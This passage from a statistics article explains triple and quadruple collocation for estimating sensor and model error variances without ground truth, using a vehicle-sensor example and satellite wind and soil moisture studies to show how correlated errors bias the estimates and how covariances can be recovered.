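The difference method gives the cameras' total error variance correctly only because the other two predictors both have a gain of 1. If the network also has a scale error, reading 10 per cent high, the method gives 0, 6 and 11, while the total error variances are 1, 5 and 10. The laser, whose gain lies between the other two, appears to make no random errors. With slightly larger scale differences, its estimate would be negative, however much data the vehicle collected.

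McColl and colleagues warn that rescaling the outputs to the same variance and then treating all the gains as 1 gives biased results. Part of each output's variance is noise, so the noise affects the scale. With all the gains set to 1, the formula reduces to C11 − C12. In the example, matching the cameras and the network to the laser's variance of 101 gives an error variance of 2.9 for both the laser and the cameras. These two estimates must be equal, because the two outputs now have the same variance and C12 is common to both.

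### Winds over the ocean

Stoffelen developed triple collocation because two noisy instruments cannot calibrate each other. Suppose the eastward component of the wind averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, and a reference instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 2. When the reference reads 10, the true wind is usually lower, because weaker winds are more common than stronger ones, so the reading is more likely to include a positive error than a negative one. For Gaussian winds and errors, the average true value is 10 × 25/(25 + 4), or 8.6. A perfect second instrument would therefore seem to read 14 per cent low. Correcting for this requires the size of the reference's errors, which cannot be determined from two instruments. Their two variances and one covariance give three equations, but there are four unknowns: their relative gain, the variance of the truth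 and two error variances. A third instrument adds three equations and only two unknowns, making six of each.

Stoffelen applied the method to data from March 1995, using buoys as the reference:

| System | Gain relative to buoys | Error standard deviation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Buoys | 1 | 2.02 and 1.89 |
| Satellite radar | 0.97 and 0.95 | 1.89 and 1.62 |
| Forecast model | 1.06 and 1.07 | 1.11 and 1.15 |

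The paired figures are for wind along and across the satellite's track. Stoffelen used these components rather than wind speed because speed cannot be negative, so random errors in a light wind make it look stronger on average. The dataset contained 40,091 matched triplets but only 1,465 independent buoy measurements, because many radar measurements were matched to the same buoy measurement. Stoffelen suggests that the small number of buoy measurements may explain why the radar's two gains differ.

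Outliers strongly affect covariances, so Stoffelen discarded any triplet in which two calibrated values differed by more than three times their combined error. This removed about 1 per cent of the data. Stoffelen then recalculated the errors and gains and repeated the test, for six rounds in all.

The buoys can serve as the reference despite being the noisiest system, because their noise averages out of the covariances. An error in their gain, however, would carry over to everything calibrated against them. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025) tested this in simulations in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*. Giving the reference a bias of up to 10 metres per second, or noise of up to 5, made almost no difference to the error estimates. A 20 per cent error in its gain put the estimates off by about 20 per cent.

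That result seems to conflict with McColl and colleagues' statement that the choice of reference does not affect the error estimates, because the errors are in different units. McColl and colleagues give each system's error on that system's own scale, while Balasubramaniam and Ruf convert it to the scale of the truth, which requires a correct reference gain. A vehicle that needs its errors in true metres therefore also needs a correct reference gain.

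### Correlation with the truth

McColl and colleagues noticed that the same covariances also give each predictor's correlation with the truth. The part of predictor 1's output variance that comes from the truth is C12·C13/C23. Dividing it by the whole variance gives the squared correlation:

ρ1² = C12·C13/(C11·C23)

This *extended triple collocation* needs no new assumptions, except that the analyst must supply the sign of each predictor's correlation with the truth. The covariances between predictors would be the same if all three signs were reversed.

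In the vehicle, the correlations are 0.995 for the laser, 0.976 for the cameras and 0.958 for the network. Rescaling the cameras' readings would not change their correlation, so using correlation avoids the choice between 4, 4.9 and 5. But correlation depends on how much the true gap varies. On a motorway where the gaps have a variance of only 10, the cameras' correlation falls to 0.82 even though the cameras have not changed. Correlation shows how well a predictor follows changes in the gap on a particular road, while error variance is more useful for judging the predictor itself.

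McColl and colleagues applied the method to three satellite wind products, each matched with buoys and a forecast model. One product's eastward wind measurements had an error standard deviation of 1.05 metres per second and a correlation of 0.985, estimated from 32,317 triplets. Its northward wind measurements had the largest error of the three but not the lowest correlation. The product may have been more sensitive to the wind as well as noisier, though McColl and colleagues caution that an error in the model could have produced the same pattern.

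### How much data the scale model needs

Zwieback and colleagues derived the standard errors for the simpler model, in which all gains are 1. When the three error variances are equal and the errors are Gaussian, the standard error of each variance estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is √(5/n). This is 22 per cent for 100 triplets, the commonly recommended minimum, and 10 per cent for 500. When the variances differ, they recommend the same formula as a cautious bound for the predictor with the largest variance. The formula gives a standard error that is far too low for the most precise predictor, such as the vehicle's laser, which needs 5,100 triplets to reach 10 per cent.

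They also showed that the square root of a variance estimate, used as a typical error in metres, is slightly too low on average. If the errors are not Gaussian, the term 2v1² in the standard error formula becomes the average fourth power of the errors minus v1². A sensor with occasional large errors therefore needs more data than a calculation that assumes Gaussian errors would give.

Zwieback and colleagues could not extend the exact analysis to unknown gains, because each estimated gain is a ratio of two related random quantities. Analysts often use the bootstrap instead, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the results vary. For large samples, triple collocation behaves to first order like the difference method applied to correctly rescaled outputs, so estimating the gains adds almost nothing to the standard errors of the variances. With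 the cameras reading 10 per cent low, the standard error of the laser's variance at 1,000 items is about 0.25, compared with 0.23 when all the gains are known to be 1.

Estimating the gains precisely requires varied data. With 100 items and a truth variance of 100, the cameras' gain has a standard error of about 0.02, so a 10 per cent scale error is easy to detect. In steady traffic with a truth variance of 10, the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the scale error. A vehicle should therefore check its gains on roads where the gap changes a lot.

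### Recent applications

Triple collocation is most useful where no trustworthy reference exists. *Summarizing multiple aspects of triple collocation analysis in a single diagram* (2024) describes a case over the western North Atlantic, far from the ground stations that scientists normally use to check measurements of airborne particles. A polarimeter and a lidar on the same research aircraft, along with satellite sensors, measured aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light the particles block. Analysis of 2,344 triplets gave error standard deviations of 0.064 for the polarimeter and 0.027 for the lidar, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.93. A quality filter that discarded about half the triplets reduced the polarimeter's error standard deviation to 0.044, and the researchers could measure this improvement without knowing any correct values.

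Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* to evaluate a neural network that estimates winds from the movement of clouds and water vapour in satellite images. They compared it with weather balloons and the operational satellite winds of the US weather agency NOAA. The network was better by 0.5 metres per second in the water vapour channels and worse in a long-wave infrared channel. The ERA5 weather reconstruction would have been a poor choice for the third dataset, because it incorporates both the operational winds and the balloon data. The balloons are not fully separate from the network either, because Vandal and colleagues fine-tuned it on balloon data.

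Balasubramaniam and Ruf had far more data, with about two million matched wind speeds from 2018 to 2024. Their four datasets were ERA5, the CYGNSS satellites (which use reflected navigation signals), the ASCAT radar and the GMI microwave radiometer. They applied triple collocation to every combination of three and obtained these error standard deviations, in metres per second:

| Datasets used | ERA5 | CYGNSS | ASCAT | GMI |
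|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, CYGNSS, ASCAT | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.43 | – |
| ERA5, CYGNSS, GMI | 0.89 | 1.32 | – | 0.45 |
| CYGNSS, ASCAT, GMI | – | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| ERA5, ASCAT, GMI | 0.81 | – | 0.30 | 0.59 |

CYGNSS has the largest errors and ERA5 the next largest, regardless of the combination used. Whether ASCAT or GMI is better depends on the combination, and ASCAT's error variance is almost four times as large in one as in another. With two million match-ups, sampling noise cannot explain such a gap. Shared errors are a more likely cause, since ERA5 incorporates winds from both ASCAT and GMI, and the developers of the CYGNSS product used ERA5 to convert its signals into wind speeds.

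## How shared errors distort the estimates, and how to detect them

The formulas for three predictors assume that no two of them share errors. Suppose the vehicle's laser and stereo cameras sit on one bracket, and the bracket's vibration makes both read long at some moments and short at others. Their errors then have a covariance of, say, 1 square metre, or a correlation of 0.5. The neural network uses a separate camera, and its errors remain uncorrelated with theirs.

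Predictors that err together disagree less, so D12 falls from 5 to 3, while D13 and D23 stay at 10 and 13. The estimated error variances are now (3 + 10 − 13)/2 = 0 for the laser, 3 for the cameras and 10 for the network. The true values are still 1, 4 and 9.

### How one correlated pair changes all three estimates

Putting D12 = v1 + v2 − 2c12 and its counterparts into the three-predictor formula gives the distortion in general:

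estimate of v1 = v1 − c12 − c13 + c23

estimate of v2 = v2 − c12 − c23 + c13

estimate of v3 = v3 − c13 − c23 + c12

Each estimate is too low by the covariances that involve its own predictor and too high by the covariance between the other two. When two predictors' errors are positively correlated, both therefore look more accurate than they are, and the third looks less accurate than it is. A negative covariance has the opposite effect.

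| Covariance of laser and cameras | Correlation | Laser (true 1) | Cameras (true 4) | Network (true 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Only the last row contains an impossible value. A covariance of 0.9 gives 0.1, 3.1 and 9.9, which are all possible variances. An engineer who weighted the outputs using these estimates would expect the average to have a typical error of 0.31 metres, but its actual typical error would be 0.99 metres, hardly better than the laser's alone.

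The more the predictors differ in precision, the less correlation it takes to do harm. If only one pair is correlated, the estimated error variance of the more precise predictor in that pair reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of its typical error to the other's. This ratio is 1/2 for the laser and the cameras, but only 1/10 for two sensors with error variances of 1 and 100.

Adding predictors reduces the distortion caused by a single correlated pair. With ten predictors and one correlated pair, averaging all the three-way estimates for each predictor gives estimates that are too low by two ninths of the covariance for each member of the pair, and too high by one thirty-sixth of it for each of the other eight. Averaging does not help if every pair has the same covariance, because every three-way estimate is too low by that amount.

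### Simulations with known correlations

Rieckh and Anthes measured the distortion with their 1,460 humidity profiles. They gave datasets X and Y independent errors of equal size, and made the errors of a third dataset, Z, by mixing X's errors with new random ones. The larger the share of X's errors in the mix, the higher the correlation between the errors of X and Z. At a correlation of about 0.2, the estimated error standard deviation was 9 per cent too low for X, 12 per cent too low for Z and 8 per cent too high for Y. At about 0.5, the estimates were 18 per cent too low for X, 37 per cent too low for Z and 14.5 per cent too high for Y. According to their formulas, these last figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.45, and at exactly 0.5 the estimates for X and Z would be 20 and 44 per cent too low.

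The distortion is worst for Z because mixing two independent errors partly cancels them, which makes Z's true error variance smaller than X's. The same covariance therefore removes a larger share of it. Above a correlation of 0.71, Z's estimated variance is negative even with unlimited data.

Rieckh and Anthes conclude that estimated standard deviations should be accurate to about 10 per cent for error correlations up to 0.2, and to 25 per cent for correlations around 0.3. This holds only when the errors are of similar size. In the vehicle, where the cameras' typical error is twice the laser's, a correlation of 0.2 makes the estimate of the laser's typical error 23 per cent too low.

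Balasubramaniam and Ruf ran similar tests on triple collocation, with 100,000 simulated wind speeds in each run and 1,000 runs per setting. The shape of the wind distribution had little effect on the results. Across five distributions, including a uniform one, the estimated standard deviations were within 0.001 metres per second of the true ones. Correlated errors distorted the estimates much more. In one example, the true error standard deviations were 0 for the reference and 5 and 2 for the other two systems. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors of those two systems, the three estimates were 0.94, 4.37 and 1.54.

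The covariance in this example is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1, so the difference method would give standard deviations of 1, 4.90 and 1.73. Triple collocation gives lower figures because it treats the shared error as extra variation in the truth that the two systems detect and the reference does not. This inflates both systems' estimated gains, and dividing by the inflated gains makes the error estimates smaller. A true wind variance of about 8 would account for all three reported figures.

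Balasubramaniam and Ruf advise against using the method when the correlation between the errors of the two non-reference systems exceeds roughly 30 to 50 per cent. In their main test of such correlations, the calculation broke down at about 30 per cent. It broke down there because the more precise system's estimated error reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the two error standard deviations, which was 0.44/1.39, or 0.32. The calculation would break down at a higher correlation for equally precise instruments, and at a lower one for instruments of very unequal precision.

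They also found that even a perfect correlation with the reference changed the estimates by less than 5 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the simulated reference had very little noise, because the distortion formulas treat all three predictors alike and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The result therefore doesn't show that such a correlation is harmless when the reference is noisy.

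### What pairwise differences cannot reveal

The distortion is one instance of a more general ambiguity. For any numbers k_i, one per predictor, adding k_i + k_j to every covariance c_ij and 2k_i to every variance v_i leaves the pairwise difference variance D_ij = v_i + v_j − 2c_ij unchanged. The variances add 2k_i + 2k_j to D_ij, and the covariance term subtracts the same amount. Therefore, no amount of data can distinguish the old error statistics from the new ones.

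No other change to the error statistics leaves the differences unchanged. If two sets of error statistics produce the same differences, the change in each covariance must be half the sum of the changes in the two variances. Setting k_i to half the change in v_i then gives the rule above. The M free numbers correspond to the M facts that Vogel and Ménard found an analyst must always supply. Some choices of k are impossible because they would produce negative variances or correlations above 1, but a wide range of choices usually remains.

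In the vehicle with the vibrating bracket, choosing −0.5 for the laser and the cameras and +0.5 for the network turns variances of 1, 4 and 9 and a covariance of 1 into variances of 0, 3 and 10 and no covariance, which are the estimates the formula gave. With three predictors, there is always exactly one solution without covariances, and the formula gives that solution even when the errors do covary. *Characterization of frequency standard instability by estimation of their covariance matrix* makes this point about clocks, where three positive estimates make independence a reasonable assumption but don't prove it. The paper applies the three-cornered hat to a year of data from three commercial caesium clocks in Turin. The clocks passed this check at intervals of up to 10 days, where all three estimated variances were positive, but failed it at the longer intervals tested, of 30 to 100 days,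 where one was always negative.

An error common to all the predictors is the simplest invisible change. Suppose that fog adds the same error to all three of the vehicle's estimates at each moment, with a variance of 25 square metres and no relation to their other errors. Every variance and covariance rises by 25, which corresponds to k = 12.5 for each predictor. The true error variances are now 26, 29 and 34, but the estimated variances remain 1, 4 and 9. The laser's typical error is now 5.1 metres, but the vehicle's computer still estimates it as 1 metre.

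If all the outputs are identical, every estimated error variance is zero, no matter how wrong the outputs are. Similarly, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that when experts agree completely on a test, their agreement doesn't rule out any possible evaluation of them.

### Why a noisy reference cannot measure correlation

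One way to look for shared errors, though it can mislead, is to subtract a trusted predictor's output from the others' and correlate the differences. Balasubramaniam and Ruf did this with satellite winds, using the ERA5 weather reconstruction as the reference. They found a strong correlation between the apparent errors of the ASCAT radar and the GMI radiometer, and suggested that it arose because ERA5 incorporates both sets of winds or because the satellites register finer detail than ERA5 does.

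The reference's own errors are a simpler explanation, because they enter both remainders. If an engineer used the neural network as the reference for the laser and the cameras, the remainders would have a covariance of 9, the network's error variance, and a correlation of 0.79 even if all three predictors' errors were independent. With the average error standard deviations that Balasubramaniam and Ruf report for ERA5, ASCAT and GMI, independent errors would produce a correlation of about 0.77. We should therefore expect a strong correlation here whether or not the two satellites share errors.

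### A check with four predictors

A fourth predictor makes a sound test possible. Let the vehicle also have a radar, predictor 4, with an error variance of 4. Four predictors can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split uses every predictor once. If all errors are uncorrelated, then

D12 + D34 = D13 + D24 = D14 + D23 = v1 + v2 + v3 + v4

In the vehicle, each of the three sums is 18. There are six pairwise difference variances and only four unknown error variances, which leaves two conditions that the data can violate, namely the two equalities between the three sums.

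The test can also use products. After centring, the average of (y1 − y3)(y2 − y4) is

c12 + c34 − c14 − c23

which is zero when the errors are uncorrelated. No predictor appears in both brackets, so no error variance enters the result, unlike in the comparison with a noisy reference. Rearranging the numbers gives two more products, (y1 − y2)(y3 − y4) and (y1 − y4)(y2 − y3). Only two of the three carry separate information, because the first average minus the second always equals the third.

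If the laser and the cameras have a covariance of 1, D12 + D34 drops to 16 while the other two sums stay at 18, and the product averages 1. The failure also shows up as disagreement between trios, because Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues proved that the four trios give consistent estimates only if these sums of covariances are equal:

| Trio used | Laser | Cameras | Network | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
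| Laser, cameras, network | 0 | 3 | 10 | – |
| Laser, cameras, radar | 0 | 3 | – | 5 |
| Laser, network, radar | 1 | – | 9 | 4 |
| Cameras, network, radar | – | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The two trios that include only one member of the correlated pair give the right answers, but we cannot tell from the data which trios those are. The same differences would arise if the laser and the cameras had independent errors with variances of 0 and 3, and the network and the radar had error variances of 10 and 5 and a covariance of 1. An engineer would rightly doubt that the laser is perfect. But if the true covariance were 0.5, this alternative explanation would give the laser a variance of 0.5 and would look plausible. The check can therefore show that some errors are correlated, but not which ones.

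It also needs a reasonable amount of data. For independent Gaussian errors, the standard error of the average product is √[(v1 + v3)(v2 + v4)/n], which is 0.89 with 100 items and 0.28 with 1,000. A covariance of 1 is therefore hard to distinguish from noise with 100 items, but is about 3.5 standard errors from zero with 1,000. Detecting a covariance of 0.5 at three standard errors takes about 2,900 items.

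The four wind datasets whose triplets disagreed fail this check. ASCAT's highest and lowest estimated error variances differ by about 0.25, and those of the other three datasets differ by 0.23 to 0.33. All four differences reflect the same imbalance. The ASCAT–ERA5 and CYGNSS–GMI covariances add up to roughly 0.25 more than the ASCAT–CYGNSS and ERA5–GMI covariances, an excess comparable to ASCAT's entire error variance. Errors shared by ASCAT and ERA5 are an obvious possible cause, because ERA5 incorporates ASCAT winds, but the differences alone cannot confirm this.

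Scale errors can also trigger the check. If the cameras read 10 per cent low and the network 10 per cent high, and the true gaps have a variance of 100, the product averages 1 even when all the random errors are independent. An engineer can avoid this false alarm by comparing products of output covariances instead. Under the model behind triple collocation, C12·C34, C13·C24 and C14·C23 are equal for any gains.

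### Shared errors that pass the check

The errors pass the check whenever

c12 + c34 = c13 + c24 = c14 + c23

Zero covariances satisfy both equalities, and so does any pattern of the form c_ij = k_i + k_j, because each sum is then k1 + k2 + k3 + k4. No other pattern satisfies them. Given covariances that do, let k1 = (c12 + c13 − c23)/2, with matching formulas for k2 and k3, so that c12, c13 and c23 have the required form. Then let k4 = c14 − k1, so that c14 does too. The two equalities then imply that c24 = c14 + c23 − c13 = k2 + k4 and c34 = c14 + c23 − c12 = k3 + k4.

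These are the same patterns that pairwise differences cannot distinguish from independence. When the covariances have this form, every trio estimates the error variance of predictor i as v_i − 2k_i, so the trios agree but are all wrong by 2k_i. With M predictors, applying the check to every group of four gives M(M − 3)/2 independent conditions, or 35 for ten predictors, but these patterns satisfy all of them.

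Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues understate how large this family is. Their theorems allow unequal covariances to pass if certain averages of products, such as that of (y1 − y3)(y2 − y4), are zero. Testing this on data adds nothing, though they present it as a further condition to test, because the truth cancels out of these products and their averages are zero for every pattern that passes. They regard unequal covariances that pass as highly unlikely in practice, and say in their conclusion that consistent trios require perfectly equal covariances.

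Fog can produce a realistic counterexample, because the laser, the cameras and the network all rely on light, while radar works well in fog. Suppose that fog adds an identical error with a variance of 4 to the three optical predictors and does not affect the radar. The optical predictors' extra errors have covariances of 4 with one another and zero with the radar's error, so the covariances are far from equal. Yet each of the three sums is 4, so the errors pass the test.

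| Predictor | True error variance in fog | Estimate from every trio |
|---|---|---|
| Laser range finder | 5 | 1 |
| Stereo cameras | 8 | 4 |
| Neural network | 13 | 9 |
| Radar | 4 | 8 |

The radar is the most accurate of the four sensors in fog, but it ranks third because the method counts its disagreement with the other three as the radar's error. An engineer who relied on the check would see all four trios agree perfectly and would reduce the radar's weight in fog, when it is most needed.

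The check does catch many common causes that affect predictors unequally. If a common disturbance adds a fixed multiple of itself to each predictor's error, the errors pass the check only when at least three of the four multiples are equal. Had the network's fog error been 20 per cent larger than the other two, the average product would have been −0.8, and about 1,700 items would have been enough to detect it at three standard errors. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) describes a related method for classifiers as "self-alarming" when independence fails. For regressors, a check of this kind is useful when it fails, but passing it is only weak evidence that the errors are independent.

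### Where shared errors come from

Because the data cannot settle the matter, an engineer has to judge from the predictors' design how likely they are to share errors.

Shared inputs are the most obvious source of shared errors. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz (2008), in *Autonomous estimates of horizontal decorrelation lengths for digital elevation models*, studied maps made from four aerial photographs of a Californian desert. Their software made two maps from each pair of photographs, one by matching the first image to the second and one by matching the second to the first. After they removed average offsets, the estimated error correlations within these pairs of maps ranged from 0.44 to 0.73. The maps in one pair had error variances of about 0.05 square metres and an error correlation of 0.5. Treating these two maps and an unrelated third map as independent would roughly halve the estimated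 error variances of the pair.

They assumed that maps from different pairs of photographs had uncorrelated errors, even when the pairs shared a photograph. They reasoned that the matching software's errors lie along a different direction for each pair. This argument is better than most because it is based on how the errors arise, but it does not account for errors caused by a defect in the shared photograph.

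Predictors with separate inputs can still share errors through their methods or the data used to build them. Balasubramaniam and Ruf note that, among weather datasets, numerical models often represent the physics in similar ways, and satellite products may use similar algorithms or be fitted to the same reference winds. Any errors in the reference carry over to everything calibrated against it. Likewise, if the labels in a training set put every lorry half a metre too far away, networks with different designs will all learn that error.

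Some items are also hard for every predictor. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried to make four spam filters as independent as they could. They gave each filter a different algorithm and its own 10 of the 57 features, and trained each on 300 emails drawn at random from a pool of 460. The test set contained 1,632 spam emails, and all four filters missed 185 of them. With the same individual miss rates but independent errors, the four filters would have had only about 49 misses in common. The training samples overlapped heavily, which may explain part of the excess, but some spam also looks like ordinary mail. The paper shows only the runs that came closest to independence, and this was one of them.

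Much the same method worked on *twonorm*, an artificial dataset in which the features vary independently within each class. All four classifiers were wrong on 5 items, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent. Giving the predictors separate features made their errors nearly independent because the features themselves were independent within each class. Real features seldom are, and language models trained on much of the same text are even further from independence.

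Hard items distort the error estimates less for regressors than for classifiers. A classifier that chooses between two labels has only one way to be wrong, so difficulty by itself makes classifiers fail together. A regressor can err in either direction. Suppose a dark scene makes all the vehicle's distance estimates noisier, but each is as likely to be too long as too short, independently of the others. The error covariances then stay at zero and the variance estimates remain valid, although they need more data. Difficulty distorts the estimates only when it shifts several predictors' errors in the same direction, as when fog makes everything look farther away.

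## Recovering error covariances from four or more predictors

The check with four predictors can show that some errors are correlated, but not which ones or by how much. An engineer with a few outside facts can use the same equations to calculate the error covariances.

### How many covariances the equations yield

The differences between M predictors' outputs provide M fewer independent equations than there are unknown error variances and covariances. If the engineer assumes that M of the covariances are zero, the equations can yield all M error variances and the remaining M(M − 3)/2 covariances.

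| Predictors | Unknowns | Equations | Facts to supply | Covariances in total | Covariances recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 21 | 14 |

Vogel and Ménard emphasise that each new predictor requires one more assumption, while the number of recoverable covariances grows roughly with the square of M. The equations yield half the covariances with five predictors and two thirds with seven.

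The supplied facts can include nonzero values. If an engineer has measured the vibration of the bracket that holds the laser and the cameras, and knows that it gives their errors a covariance of 1, that value works as well as a zero. An assumption can also be a formula that relates one unknown to others.

### Which covariances can be left free

Not every choice of M zeros works. The assumed zeros form a graph in which each predictor is a point and a line joins two predictors if the engineer assumes their error covariance is zero. Adding k_i + k_j to the error covariance of each pair i, j and 2k_i to the error variance of each predictor i is undetectable from the pairwise differences. An assumed zero rules out such a change unless k_i + k_j = 0 for that pair, so in any change that remains possible, joined predictors have opposite values of k.

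In a closed loop of three predictors joined by lines, k1 = −k2 = k3 = −k1, so k1 must be zero. Every k is likewise zero in any loop with an odd number of predictors. In a loop of four, the signs can alternate consistently, so infinitely many solutions remain. Any predictor joined to one whose k is zero must also have a k of zero. The assumptions therefore determine everything if, and only if, a chain of lines connects each predictor to a loop with an odd number of predictors.

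Vogel and Ménard reached this result by substitution. They start with one predictor's error variance, use an error covariance assumed to be zero to express it in terms of the next predictor's variance, and continue around the loop until the first variance reappears. If the loop has an even number of predictors, that variance cancels out. Their guidelines require one loop with an odd number of datasets, at least three, and at least one assumed covariance between each further dataset and some dataset already in the scheme.

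Four predictors have six pairs, so there are 15 ways to leave two error covariances free and set the other four to zero. The equations have a unique solution in the 12 cases where the two free pairs share a predictor. If the free pairs are 1–2 and 2–3, for example, the pairs set to zero form a triangle of predictors 1, 3 and 4, with predictor 2 attached to 4. In the other three cases, the free pairs have no predictor in common, the pairs set to zero form a square, and the equations have no unique solution. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2021), in *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds*, also found that 12 of the 15 possible sets of equations were solvable.

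Their equations allow for different gains, so they contain products such as C12 = b1b2T where the difference method has sums. The rule still applies because logarithms turn products into sums. Vogelzang and Stoffelen later used this transformation in *On the Accuracy and Consistency of Quintuple Collocation Analysis* to solve the problem for five systems. According to Vogel and Ménard, the earlier approach had failed for five systems because it lacked the general condition on loops. With five predictors, 162 of the 252 ways to choose five error covariances to set to zero satisfy that condition.

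### The vehicle's twelve solutions

The vehicle's laser, cameras, network and radar have error variances of 1, 4, 9 and 4, and the shared bracket gives the laser and the cameras a covariance of 1. The pairwise difference variances are

D12 = 3, D13 = 10, D14 = 5, D23 = 13, D24 = 8, D34 = 13

Suppose the engineer suspects the bracket and also suspects that the cameras and the network, which both work from images, share errors. The engineer leaves c12 and c23 free. The laser, network and radar form the triangle, and the three-predictor formula gives their variances as 1, 9 and 4. The radar's variance then gives the cameras', since v2 = D24 − v4 = 8 − 4 = 4. Finally,

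c12 = (v1 + v2 − D12)/2 = (1 + 4 − 3)/2 = 1

c23 = (v2 + v3 − D23)/2 = (4 + 9 − 13)/2 = 0

The engineer has recovered the bracket's effect and found that the second suspicion was unfounded. The formula for c12 is equivalent to averaging (y1 − y4)(y2 − y3), so with 1,000 independent items and Gaussian errors, the estimate's standard error is √[(5 × 13 + 1²)/1,000], or about 0.26.

If the engineer instead leaves c12 and c34 free, the four assumed zeros give

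v1 + v3 = 10, v1 + v4 = 5, v2 + v3 = 13, v2 + v4 = 8

The first and last equations add up to 18, and so do the middle two, so one of the four follows from the other three. Any value of v1 between 0 and 5 gives a solution without negative variances, though some of these solutions imply impossible correlations.

The 12 solvable choices all reproduce the six difference variances exactly, but they give six different answers:

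| Pairs left free | Laser | Cameras | Network | Radar | Covariances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser–cameras and any pair that shares a predictor with it | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | laser–cameras 1 |
| Network–radar and any pair that shares a predictor with it | 0 | 3 | 10 | 5 | network–radar 1 |
| Laser–network, laser–radar | −1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | both −1 |
| Laser–network, cameras–network | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | both −1 |
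| Laser–radar, cameras–radar | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 | both −1 |
| Cameras–network, cameras–radar | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | both −1 |

The third answer contains a negative variance, and the fourth and fifth make the laser error-free but give it a non-zero error covariance, which is impossible. The second is suspicious only because it makes the laser perfect. The last is entirely possible but wrong, because it halves the cameras' error variance.

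Vogelzang and Stoffelen proved a related property of their own equations. If an analyst corrects the data for the two covariances from any one solution, all the sets of equations then give that solution. In the vehicle, an engineer who believed the second answer would correct D34 from 13 to 15. Every trio would then give the same variances of 0, 3, 10 and 5. Agreement after a correction is therefore not evidence that the correction was right.

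Vogelzang and Stoffelen applied the method to ocean winds from buoys, two satellite radars and a forecast model, and used the spread between solutions to judge how well their error model fitted. Using subsets of three systems, they estimated the uncertainty in the radars' error standard deviations at 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. That is more than sampling noise alone would produce, so the error model must have been slightly wrong, perhaps in assuming that some error covariances were zero.

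### Soil moisture and a test with full matrices

Researchers who measure soil moisture from space often derive two products from one instrument, so the covariance between those products' errors is a clear candidate to leave free. *Estimating error cross‐correlations in soil moisture data sets using extended collocation analysis* (Gruber, Su and colleagues, 2016) estimated one covariance together with the error variances of four datasets. Gruber's thesis, *Estimation of error structures in remotely sensed soil moisture data sets* (2016), describes two tests. The first used 750 days of simulated data with known error correlations. The second compared products from two channels of the AMSR-E satellite radiometer with each other and with those of the ASCAT radar at 283 ground stations. A global map of the correlation between the two AMSR-E channels is blank where the estimates did not converge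 to a meaningful value.

Gruber and colleagues required every dataset to belong to a trio with mutually independent errors. With four datasets, this allows only one free covariance. Vogel and Ménard show that this is stricter than necessary, because a dataset outside the first trio needs only one partner with independent errors. In *Error characterization of soil moisture satellite products*, Pierdicca, Fascetti and colleagues proposed another four-dataset method that allows correlated errors.

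Vogel and Ménard tested their scheme on four artificial datasets, each with values at 25 points along a line, so each dataset's error variance becomes a 25 by 25 matrix. The diagonal holds the error variance at each point, and the other entries show how the errors at different points vary together. The same formulas apply to each entry separately. Vogel and Ménard generated the errors from 20,000 random draws and compared two ways of estimating dataset 4's error matrix. Both used datasets 1, 2 and 3 as the basic triangle. One then estimated the matrix from the difference between datasets 4 and 1 alone, while the other treated datasets 1, 2 and 4 as a second independent triangle.

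In the first experiment, only the pairs 2–4 and 3–4 had correlated errors. Using the single link to dataset 1 recovered all four error matrices and both covariance matrices exactly. Using the second triangle required the false assumption that the errors of datasets 2 and 4 were uncorrelated. Their covariance was about 0.6 at each point, so the estimate of dataset 4's error variance was too low by the same amount. Vogel and Ménard calculated the differences from the same sampled error statistics they then tried to recover, so the exact match confirms the algebra but does not show how much data the method needs.

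They next gave datasets 2 and 3 positively correlated errors. As in any trio with one such pair, the estimated variance of the third member, dataset 1, was too high. Dataset 4's variance was estimated through its link to dataset 1, which reversed the sign of the error and made the estimate too low. The single link was still more accurate for dataset 4 when the correlation was small, but the second triangle was more accurate when it was large. With the large correlation, both schemes estimated a negative covariance between datasets 2 and 4, although the true one was positive, and assuming zero would have been more accurate than either estimate.

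Vogel and Ménard therefore advise using the most nearly independent datasets for the basic loop, because errors in that loop spread to all the other estimates. They also advise linking each further dataset to the one whose error correlation with it is known most accurately. Long chains are not necessarily worse than short ones, since errors in the assumptions enter with alternating signs and may partly cancel.

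Analysts can also sometimes make an assumption more accurate by preparing the data. Nielsen, Gleisner and colleagues (*Estimation of refractivity uncertainties and vertical error correlations in collocated radio occultations*, 2022) applied the matrix method to 15,597 matched profiles of the atmosphere from satellites, weather balloons and forecasts. With only three datasets, they had to assume that all three error covariances were zero. They therefore chose forecasts that had not used the satellite or balloon profiles being compared, and smoothed all three datasets to the same vertical scale so that no two would share fine detail that the third lacked.

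### Recovery without knowing which errors are correlated

A faulty sensor or an unusual scene can create an unexpected correlation. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz therefore assume only that few covariances are large, without specifying which. They borrowed the idea from *compressed sensing*, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns when most of the unknowns are zero.

Many sets of variances and covariances fit the differences exactly. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz take the one with the smallest sum of absolute values,

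|v1| + … + |vM| + |c12| + |c13| + …

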